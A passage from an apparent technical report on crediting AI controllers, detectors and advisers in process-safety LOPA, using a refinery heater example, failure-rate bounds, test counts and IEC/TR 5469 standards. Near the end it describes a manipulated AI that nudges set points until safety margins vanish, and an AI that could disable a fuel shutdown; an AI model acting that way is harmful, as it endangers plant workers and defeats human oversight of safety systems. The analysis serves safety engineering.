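An AI controller may also cause fewer upsets than whatever it replaced. An operator who adjusts valves every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 adjustments a year. At the typical error probability of 0.01 for a trained person, about 350 of them would be mistakes. Nearly all would be harmless, but if one adjustment in 35,000 led to a dangerous deviation, manual control would cause one such deviation a year. An AI controller that caused one a year would be no worse, and the companies say their controllers are steadier than the operators were.

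The argument is good for the column at Yokkaichi, where people did the work before. It is weaker for the heater, where the AI would replace a loop that already works. Sakura says his company deliberately left such loops alone and looked for a task that still needed frequent action by operators. Such tasks are common. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*, a Yokogawa vice president estimates that 50 to 70 percent of control points run without manual intervention, though he says there are no accurate figures.

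Operators who no longer do a task also get worse at it. In the formula that Bridges and his co-authors use for operator error, the factor for practice is about 2.6 for an operator who performs a response weekly and about 27 for one who performs it yearly. If the AI does so well that operators rarely take over, their error rate when they do could rise about tenfold. A company can prevent this by scheduling drills to replace the practice that daily work no longer provides.

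A lower rate of upsets is plausible, and the analyst should use it if there is evidence for it. That evidence should include a count of the times the AI took the process into a dangerous state, including every time an alarm or interlock caught it. Energy savings and product quality are not evidence of a lower rate.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a controller causes dangerous failures at a steady rate of λ a year. The probability that it has none in T years is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that probability to 5 percent:

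**e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T**

After one year without a dangerous failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such failures is 3 a year. An analyst who wants to enter 0.1 a year from operating experience alone needs about 30 years without a dangerous failure, or about 47 years if one occurs. The 35-day test at Yokkaichi would support a claim of no better than 31 failures a year.

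The years of operation can come from several controllers, so ten controllers could supply 30 years in three calendar years. But the controllers have to run the same version of the model, or versions whose differences don't matter, in similar service and over a similar range of conditions. If all ten have run only through three mild winters, their record gives little evidence of how they would perform in a hard one.

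The bound is a cautious figure for the AI controller's failure rate, not a best guess. A controller with a true rate of 0.1 failures a year has a 90 percent chance of a first year without failures, but one that fails once a year on average still has a 37 percent chance, so such a year could come from either. Marszal also describes the ordinary loop's 0.1 as a 90 or 99 percent confidence limit, so an analyst who entered a best guess for the AI would be comparing it with a cautious figure for the loop.

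The formula also assumes a steady rate, which an AI controller may not have. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assessors can calculate cautious bounds for software without treating each test as independent of the last. But no formula helps if the plant starts to operate in a way that the record doesn't cover.

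Thirty years may seem too long to require of a technology that changes every few months, and assessors can use evidence other than operating time. Littlewood and colleagues start from a limited belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure probability is below a certain value, and assume the worst about everything else. The same reasoning works for a yearly rate. If an assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the rate is 0.1 a year or less, the worst-case expected rate after one year without a failure is about 0.14 a year. With 50 percent confidence, it is about 0.38 a year.

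Good engineering evidence could therefore replace most of the 30 years, but somebody has to justify the 90 percent. For safety software, some assessors rely on the strict development process that the standards require. Littlewood and colleagues say they have come across this argument but don't recommend it. Suppliers of ordinary control functions are free to choose their own development methods, according to Markussen and colleagues, so even that argument is usually unavailable for an AI controller.

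IEC 61511 sets a floor of about 0.1 a year on the failure frequency that analysts can enter for the ordinary control system, which includes the AI. That floor alone doesn't justify entering 0.1 for a controller with one year of experience.

### The heater with an AI controller

Suppose an AI controller now moves the heater's flow valve directly. The target is still 10⁻⁵ fires a year, and the operator still misses one alarm in ten. These are the PFDs that the fuel shutdown needs if the analyst relies on operating experience alone:

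| Clean record | Upper bound on AI failures | PFD needed, with the alarm | PFD needed, if the alarm gets no credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 a year | 3×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| 3 years | 1 a year | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |

If the AI controller fails once a year, the shutdown needs a PFD of 10⁻⁴, the lowest in the SIL 3 range. If it fails 3 times a year, the shutdown needs a PFD of about 3×10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 range. The shutdown with two transmitters and two valves has a PFD of 0.0009. With 3 controller failures a year, the heater would catch fire 2.7×10⁻⁴ times a year, 27 times the target.

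Better instruments won't solve this, because the PFD also includes human error. Bridges thinks that human error makes even a PFD of 0.001 nearly impossible to achieve, and a forgotten bypass can easily add more than 3×10⁻⁵ to it. At 1 failure a year, the alarm and the shutdown together also have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100,000, which is above the threshold of 10,000 at which IEC 61511 requires the company to reconsider the design first.

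The last column matters because the heater's alarm may earn no credit when an AI controls the heater. The operator may have too little time to respond, or may have no way to cut the fuel that the AI can't reverse. Markussen and colleagues don't accept a manual override as independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. With no credit for the alarm and 3 failures a year, the shutdown would have to act more than once a year. HSE then measures its reliability in dangerous failures per hour instead of PFD. A target of 10⁻⁵ fires a year is about 1.1×10⁻⁹ per hour, and HSE accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ for any such system.

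Limiting the AI to advice doesn't necessarily reduce the protection that LOPA requires. Suppose the AI gives dangerous advice three times a year and the operator accepts it once. LOPA then counts the cause as operator error, and under the rule that counts each shift only once, the same shift gets no credit for responding to the alarm. The shutdown needs a PFD of 10⁻⁵, stricter than the 3×10⁻⁵ for an AI that moves the valve itself. The rule exaggerates the difference, but the concern behind it is reasonable, because an operator who has just accepted a low flow as sensible may be slow to believe the alarm.

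### Making demands rarer

Markussen and colleagues describe an argument that would make the frequency of AI errors seem unimportant. If a few measurements are enough to define when the process is safe, and an automatic shutdown with its own sensors acts on them, it may be possible to argue that AI in the control function can't harm safety, because the shutdown will act whatever the AI does.

That is true of any one demand if the shutdown works, but the shutdown sometimes fails, and the number of fires is proportional to the number of times it has to act. HSE therefore wants designers to consider how control failures could raise the demand rate on a safety system. A company that puts an AI controller on the heater can keep that rate down in several ways.

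The most effective design keeps the ordinary flow loop in place, lets the AI change only the loop's set point, and puts fixed limits on that set point. Without the limits, the loop would follow any set point the AI sent, including one below the flow the tubes need. Engineers can test such a limit in an afternoon by sending it flows that are too low and checking that it rejects them, but they can't test the model in every situation it might meet. A dangerously low flow then requires a failure of the loop or the limit, so the analyst can reasonably return to a frequency of about 0.1 a year.

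The limit has to be outside the model, where retraining can't change it. It also has to account for combinations of settings. A flow that is safe at half fire may be too low at full fire, so if the AI also controls the fuel, the minimum flow has to rise with the firing rate.

The analyst should count the limit as a reason for a lower cause frequency, not as a separate protection layer. When a failure of the control system starts the scenario, IEC 61511 allows credit for only one layer on that system. If the analyst used that credit for the limit, the alarm could not be credited, and the heater would have no more credited protection than before.

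If the AI has to move the valve directly, a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from closing completely can serve much the same purpose. It works regardless of what the software does, as long as the flow at the stop is enough to cool the tubes.

Fallback control is less effective. The control system monitors the model and hands over to a conventional loop if the model stops responding, if its inputs leave the range it was trained on, or if an operator switches it off. This reduces the frequency only by the share of failures caught in time. If the fallback catches 80 percent of them, 3 failures a year become 0.6. It will catch a crashed computer, but it may well miss a valve position that is plausible and wrong, just as a standby processor misses faults that the diagnostics don't detect. The company would have to feed the controller a range of faults and count how many trigger the handover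 before it could claim any figure.

Switching off the AI also requires another way to control the process. The heater has a working conventional loop. At Yokkaichi, operators have to go back to adjusting two valves by hand, which they now seldom do.

| Design | Dangerous low flows | PFD the shutdown needs, with the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI moves the valve, one clean year | 3 a year | 3×10⁻⁵ |
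| The same, with a fallback that catches 80 percent | 0.6 a year | 1.7×10⁻⁴ |
| AI changes the set point within tested limits, with the ordinary loop underneath | About 0.1 a year | 10⁻³ |

Treating each new version of the model as a change to the plant keeps the analyst from applying an old version's record to a new one, though it doesn't lower any of these frequencies. Bridges and colleagues note that LOPA's rules set minimum standards of upkeep for the causes of accidents as well as for the protection layers, so a company that enters a figure for its AI controller has to maintain whatever makes that figure true. Before a new version takes over, the company should review what has changed, repeat the simulator tests and check that the limits still apply. It should also keep the old version ready, as the staff at Yokkaichi do.

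A trial period in which the new version only gives advice is also useful, because engineers can count its dangerous suggestions without exposing the heater to them. Six months with no dangerous suggestions would give an upper bound of 6 a year on their rate. That is poor evidence by itself, but the trial may reveal an obvious mistake. If the set point has firm limits, the heater's safety doesn't depend on that bound, and the plant can update the model more freely.

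Changes to the plant must also trigger a review of the AI controller, because a new feed, a replaced pump or a higher firing rate can make an unchanged model wrong. If the refinery begins switching to heavier oil every month, its AI controller's failure rate rises sixtyfold, but the refinery will probably treat the switch as a purchasing decision and may not review the controller.

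## Deciding whether an AI function can be credited as a layer

A company can also propose AI as a safeguard. The analyst then applies the same tests as for any other layer: specificity, independence, dependability and auditability. At the heater, a company might propose AI in four places:

| Proposal | At the heater | Most credit under present rules | Test it is likeliest to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
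| Interlock or output limit in the BPCS | A model turns the fuel down when it predicts overheating, or a limit restricts what the AI controller can do | A factor of 10, using one of the BPCS places | Independence |
| Alarm or fault detector | A model watches many sensors and warns the operator | A factor of 10, shared with the operator | Dependability |
| Advice to the operator | A model explains an alarm and suggests a response | None of its own | Independence |
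| Logic of a SIF | A model decides when to shut off the fuel | None in practice, unless engineers can fully verify the model | Auditability |

### An interlock or limit inside the control system

IEC 61511 limits BPCS layers according to where a function runs, regardless of how its logic was developed. A learned interlock in the BPCS can therefore be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. It counts as one of the two BPCS layers that the standard allows, or as the only one if a BPCS failure starts the scenario.

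At the heater, other functions already fill these places. If the flow loop or an AI controller causes the low flow, the tube-temperature alarm takes the only place. If the pump fails, the alarm and the minimum-fire action take both. The learned interlock adds credit only if one of the others doesn't qualify, for example because the operator has too little time. Moving the interlock to separate hardware with its own sensors would exempt it from the count, but the limit of 10 would still apply.

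Separate hardware doesn't make two models independent, though. If engineers train the interlock on the same simulator as the AI controller, both may misjudge the same pump failure. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC discuss this problem in TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When both the main system and its monitor use AI, designers have to consider how independent the two are. Comparing two models trained on the same data is also likely to miss situations absent from the data.

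One design in TR 5469 is a simpler model trained on the main model's output. The simpler model may be useful for catching odd behavior, but it would be a poor layer in a LOPA because it learned what is normal from the system it is supposed to check. Suppose it misses 5 percent of pump failures but 30 percent of the AI controller's own mistakes. An analyst could then credit it in the scenario where the pump fails, but not in the one where the AI causes the low flow.

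A fixed limit on the AI's flow set point is much easier to verify because nothing in it is learned. But it can't restore the flow when a pump stops, so it is not a layer in that scenario. When the cause is a bad set point, crediting the limit would use the only available layer credit and leave none for the alarm, so the limit should still be counted in the cause frequency.

Limits also have to allow for the time the process takes to react. The firebox stays hot for a while after the fuel is cut, so a limit that acts only when the tubes reach their maximum temperature acts too late. According to TR 5469, a monitor on such a system has to act while a safe state is still reachable. If the limits are too tight, however, the AI does little more than follow them, and the company loses the benefit of using it.

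### An alarm that can see more

An AI detector could detect problems that the heater's ordinary instruments miss. In the California accident, the flow meter showed adequate flow while the tubes overheated. A model that compared the measured flow with tube temperatures and firing might have detected the inconsistency.

An earlier warning can also allow an operator response to be credited when it would otherwise be too slow. In the example of a heater running closer to its limit, the operator had 15 minutes before the tubes burst and needed 8 to respond, slightly more than the 7.5 allowed. If a detector warned the operator five minutes earlier, 10 minutes would be allowed and the response would qualify.

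The detector and the operator form a single layer, and their failure probabilities add up. If drills support a PFD of 0.06 for the operator, the detector can miss at most 4 percent of real events without pushing the total above 0.1. If the operator's PFD is already 0.1, the detector can't miss any.

The usual measures of a model's performance don't give its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose engineers test a detector on 10,000 hourly records, ten of which show a dangerous loss of flow. A detector that never sounds an alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time but have a PFD of 1. A classifier that reports 99 percent confidence doesn't necessarily have a PFD of 0.01 either, and TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence.

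False alarms matter too, because they affect the operator, who is the other half of the layer. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which tells plant owners to compare a system's false positives with how often the real event happens. If the heater loses flow 0.2 times a year and the detector raises one false alarm a week, there are 260 false alarms for each real one. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more real events. The company therefore has to test the detector and the operator together, at the sensitivity setting the plant will use.

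A model that detects equipment faults, such as a sticking fuel valve, is not a layer, because it can't stop an accident that has already begun. Its benefit belongs in the SIL calculation. If it found half of a valve's dangerous faults immediately and the plant repaired them at once, the valve's PFD would fall from 0.01 to 0.005. The company would need evidence that the model finds half the faults, and finding them doesn't lower the PFD unless someone acts on them.

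### Advice from the system that caused the problem

Suppose the AI controller misinterprets a change of feed and cuts the heater's flow. The tube-temperature alarm sounds, and the operator asks the same AI what is wrong. It answers that the flow is correct and that a temperature sensor has probably failed. The operator has separate sensors and a separate way to cut the fuel, but the decision to use them depends on the system that caused the upset. The operator's response is therefore not independent and should get no credit.

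Advice from a separate model avoids that problem but still has to be right most of the time. Suppose an operator without advice fails one time in ten, an operator with good advice fails one time in 20, and one with wrong but plausible advice fails eight times in ten. If *w* is the share of alarms on which the advice is wrong:

**Operator's PFD = (1 − w) × 0.05 + w × 0.8**

| How often the advice is wrong | Operator's PFD |
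| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.05 |
| One time in 20 | 0.09 |
| One time in ten | 0.13 |
| Half the time, as when the adviser also caused the upset | 0.43 |

With these figures, the operator loses the credit if the advice is wrong more than about one time in 15. Even perfect advice earns no extra credit under the rule that Bridges and his co-authors use, which allows no operator response a PFD below 0.1. So adding an AI adviser can only reduce the credit a company takes in a LOPA, although the plant may well be safer.

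Advice probably helps little at the heater because the operator is instructed to cut the fuel first and look for the cause afterward. It could help much more on a complex unit, where an operator who has to diagnose an unexpected fault currently gets no credit. But advice on faults that nobody has anticipated is hard to test. A company that provides an AI adviser should include some wrong advice in its drills to find out how often operators reject it.

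### A study that calls the control system AI

Wen (2023) applied LOPA to "human-AI collaboration" in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, using "AI" to mean the ordinary control system, the alarms and the SIS. Wen lists the lack of further work on machine-learning controllers as a limitation, so the results are not evidence about learned models.

The example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and can burst if too much material flows in. Wen starts from a deviation in the control system, treats it as always present, and multiplies the PFDs of four layers to get an accident probability of 10⁻⁷. One of the layers is the control loop, with a PFD of 0.01, a tenth of the minimum IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary BPCS layer.

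Correcting that figure alone raises the result to 10⁻⁶, but it isn't the only problem. The operator's response to an alarm and the manual shutdown presumably depend on the same shift, which under the stricter rule can earn only one credit. And if the control system starts the scenario, only one BPCS layer may count. Assuming that the BPCS carries the alarm, the control loop gets nothing:

| Layer | Wen | With the BPCS limit of 0.1 | Also counting the shift once | Also treating the BPCS as the cause |
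| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control loop | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No credit |
| Operator's response to alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SIS | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Manual shutdown | 0.01 | 0.01 | No credit | No credit |
| Accident probability | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |

The final figure is 10,000 times the original, with no change to the equipment.

Wen also built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. It includes ten kinds of equipment and system failure and 15 influences on people, such as fatigue and poor procedures. Wen took the probabilities from an offshore equipment database, a nuclear human-error database and expert judgment. The network gives an accident probability between 7.6×10⁻⁶ and 1.1×10⁻⁴, which is 76 to 1,100 times the LOPA result. A higher result is plausible because a network can include causes that simple multiplication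 leaves out, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the estimates.

Wen concludes that human participation is a significant way to compensate for AI failure, because both results are lower than the 8.15×10⁻⁴ from an earlier fault tree, by Thepmanee, that left people out. But that figure is wrong, because it was calculated from the components' probabilities of getting through a year without a failure, mislabeled as probabilities of failure. For example, the pressure transmitter fails 500 times per million hours, or 4.38 times a year, so its chance of getting through a year without a failure is e^(−4.38) = 0.0125, which the study lists as its probability of failure. At the stated failure rates and without repairs, nearly every component would fail within the year, so the comparison can't show how much people help.

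### How many demands a claim needs

A company can support a PFD by testing the function on many demands. Suppose the function fails each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the PFD is no higher than *p*, the company needs enough clean demands to make that chance 5 percent or less:

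**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p**

This is the counterpart, for demands, of the 3 ÷ T bound for years of operation. One failure increases the number considerably:

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands with no failure | Demands with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.04 (the detector paired with a drilled operator) | 74 | 117 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

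A function whose true PFD barely meets the claimed value will almost certainly fail the test. A function with a true PFD of 0.05 has only a 23 percent chance of passing 29 demands, and even one with a true PFD of 0.01 has a 75 percent chance. A company that wants to claim 0.1 therefore needs a function with a true PFD well below 0.1 to have a good chance of passing.

The test demands also have to occur in roughly the same mix as in the plant. A model that isn't changing gives the same answer every time to the same inputs, so replaying one pump failure 29 times counts as one test. The 29 demands should include fast and slow losses of flow, light and heavy oil, high and low firing, and faulty sensors. Engineers must also keep these cases out of the training data, because the model may have memorized the right answer to a case it has already seen.

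Testing on deliberately difficult cases is a good way to find faults, but the model's failure rate on them is not its PFD. If the model fails half of these cases and they make up 2 percent of real demands, they contribute 0.01 to the PFD.

### What simulated demands can prove

The heater loses flow 0.2 times a year on average, so waiting for 29 real demands would take 145 years. Companies can use historical records, but those contain few accidents, so most of the evidence has to come from a simulator.

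Suppose a share *s* of real demands involves something that the simulator gets wrong or leaves out, such as partly blocked tubes. The tests provide no evidence about those demands, so a cautious analyst assumes that the function fails all of them. If *p* is the upper bound from the simulated tests:

**Highest PFD = (1 − s) × p + s**

With 299 clean simulated demands, *p* is 0.01. If the simulator misrepresents 5 percent of real demands, the highest PFD is about 0.06, which is still low enough to credit the function with a factor of 10. If it misrepresents 10 percent, the highest PFD is 0.109, and the function gets no credit. Running 30,000 clean demands instead of 299 would lower that PFD only to about 0.1. To support a PFD of 0.01, the company would have to show that its simulator is right about more than 99 percent of the demands the plant will ever produce.

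TR 5469 recommends checking simulators against physical tests. Before engineers rely on a simulator, they should establish that it suits the purpose, that it can reveal faults, that its code is sound, and that its results match reality closely enough. At the heater, they could reduce the flow briefly at low fire and compare the measured and predicted tube temperatures. But they can't safely heat the tubes until one bursts, so the simulator's predictions remain least certain in the conditions where the safeguard matters most.

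### Why an update starts the count again

In ordinary safety software, an engineer can often change one protective function and show that the others still work as before. This may not be possible with a trained model. TR 5469 points out that training data added to deal with one risk can also change how the model handles others. If engineers retrain the heater's detector to recognize blocked tubes, it may become worse at recognizing a failed pump.

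The new version therefore has to pass the 29 or 299 demands again. If engineers used demands that the old version failed to retrain the model, those demands no longer count as independent tests, and the engineers need new ones. A company that updates its model every month needs a large supply of new test cases, or a good argument that each update can't affect the function.

A model that keeps learning while it runs has no fixed version to test. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, warns that continuous changes move a function away from its tested behavior. The report's classification allows learning during operation only where the AI has no effect on a safety function.

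### AI in the shutdown logic

The evidence is much harder to collect if the model is part of the fuel shutdown. That function needs a PFD of 0.001, and its sensors, logic unit and valves already account for 0.0009, which leaves 0.0001 for the model. Demonstrating a PFD that low from tests alone would take about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, and the simulator would have to misrepresent far fewer than one in 10,000 real demands.

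Companies usually justify safety software by its development process, but with a learned model, the training data largely replace the specification. An assessor can test what the model does but has no written rule to compare each part of it with, so auditability is likely to be the first obstacle to crediting it as a protection layer.

TR 5469 sorts AI into three technology classes according to how far engineers can overcome this problem:

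- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** engineers can't do it with existing standards and don't know of additional methods that would be enough.

A simple formula whose coefficients an engineer has chosen or checked can be Class I. Large neural networks are more likely to be Class II or III, although the ordinary software that runs them may be Class I.

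The report separately sorts AI by how a company uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the heater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Decides when to close the fuel valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make such decisions | Diagnoses a sticking fuel valve |
| B1 and B2 | Only helps to develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can make automatic decisions, B2 if it can't | Helps engineers write the shutdown program |
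| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controls the flow, and so changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separate enough not to affect it | Calculates fuel costs on an isolated computer |

According to the report, there is no known adequate set of methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C. So a Class III model is a problem even if it only controls the process and a conventional shutdown provides the protection. Level C also includes AI that adds protection and whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable, such as an extra alarm that isn't credited in the LOPA. If the alarm's tenfold risk reduction is needed to meet the LOPA target, the alarm no longer fits that description, even if its software hasn't changed.

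### Where the standards stand

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI in 2024, and some explicitly prohibited it. The third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, will begin to change this.

The scope of draft Part 1 of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes Class I software, and Class II software in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't include Class III software, although a note allows the SIL concept to apply to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for running a Class III model, but the SIL would not cover the model's decisions.

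Part 3, which covers software, doesn't match Part 1. A sentence in the draft scope on BSI's site lists Classes I, II and III as covered, and only a note mentions TS 22440. The sentence looks like an editing error, since its wording is garbled and its clause numbers for the class definitions differ from those in Part 1. Read literally, it would include software for which TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods. Companies should wait for the published text before relying on this scope.

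Voting on Part 1 closed on November 13, 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. Voting on Part 7, which has a revised annex on using a product's operating record as evidence, closed the same day. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 in June.

TS 22440 isn't ready either. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the requirements part as a project. The examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Without these documents, a company that wants to use a Class II model has to build much of the argument itself.

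A new IEC 61508 also doesn't automatically change the rules for process plants. In February 2026, IEC was still selling the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, with its 2017 amendment, as the current version, so the limits of 10 and of two BPCS layers still apply.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, advises companies to fill the gap with "alternative safety arguments". Its 2024 publication, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, also recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe, as is the case at the heater.

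### What the security agencies advise

CISA and its partners advise in their guidance that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators.

It is unclear which kinds of AI the sentence covers. The second reason applies mainly to language models, which usually include some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. It applies less to a small model that estimates tube temperature from six sensors. Elsewhere CISA notes, without objecting, that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state. The guidance therefore comes close to banning language models in safety functions,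 and it warns strongly about other kinds of AI.

It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises plants to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI and to include the AI's new failure modes in their safety procedures. The agencies warn that AI may not meet the standards for safety certification, and they leave open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't give a PFD or a number of tests, so an analyst can't use it to calculate a credit.

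### Should AI stay out of protection layers altogether?

Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that protection layers should remain "deterministic, independently validated, and architecturally separated" from AI. He has little doubt that AI can improve industrial performance, and he accepts it in control if people can limit, monitor, validate and override it.

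Koelemij notes that AI safety researchers mostly try to make a model trustworthy, whereas process safety engineers assume that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong and examine what happens then. He concludes that a system that runs the process should not also be the final protection against its own mistakes. He adds that an attacker could manipulate an AI that still appears to work normally. The AI might move set points a little at a time, with each change plausible by itself, until the plant had little margin left.

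This is a convincing argument against giving an AI controller any *authority over* the protection layers. Koelemij would not let AI change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. The heater's figures support him, because the chance that an AI has disabled the fuel shutdown uses up some of the shutdown's allowed PFD, just as the chance that an intruder has disabled it does. Letting the AI adjust a trip setting would have to bring a very large benefit to justify that added risk.

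The argument is weaker against having any AI *inside* a layer. A trained model that no longer changes can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same inputs, but its output is hard to predict for inputs that nobody has tried. Operators are neither deterministic nor transparent, and LOPA still credits them with reducing risk by a factor of 10 if they have enough time and training.

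If a model is simple enough, engineers can solve the prediction problem. Suppose a learning algorithm produces a straight-line formula for the lowest safe flow at each firing rate. An engineer can plot that line alongside the flow the tubes need, as determined by a heat calculation, and confirm that the line never falls below the required flow between minimum and full fire. The graph covers every firing rate, so the engineer doesn't need a sample of test demands. TR 5469 allows engineers to treat such a model as Class I once they have analyzed and verified what it learned. They may also extract the rule and write it as ordinary software.

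At that point, however, the safeguard contains hardly any AI. The algorithm helped find a formula, which the engineer checked as if a colleague had proposed it. The AI functions that would add the most protection to a plant, such as recognizing a dangerous combination among hundreds of sensors, are usually impossible to check completely. For those, Koelemij's rule is the right default today, at least for a SIF. A factor of 10 outside the SIS is more defensible if the function is independent and the company has representative tests, since the claim is modest and testing 29 demands is feasible.

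A company can also use a complex model without taking credit for it. The model could request a fuel shutdown while the conventional logic keeps its own sensors and can always shut off the fuel by itself. Engineers would have to ensure that the model can't block or delay a shutdown, and that its connection doesn't give an attacker a way into the SIS. The LOPA result would stay the same, but the model might prevent an accident like the one in California.

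Such a model can still do harm through false alarms, because each unnecessary shutdown leads to a restart. In the earlier example, one day of startup added about 3×10⁻⁶ to the yearly risk of a death. Four false shutdowns a year would add about 1.1×10⁻⁵, which is more than the heater's whole target. Before connecting the model to the fuel valve, the company should run it for about a year and count how often it would have shut the heater down unnecessarily.
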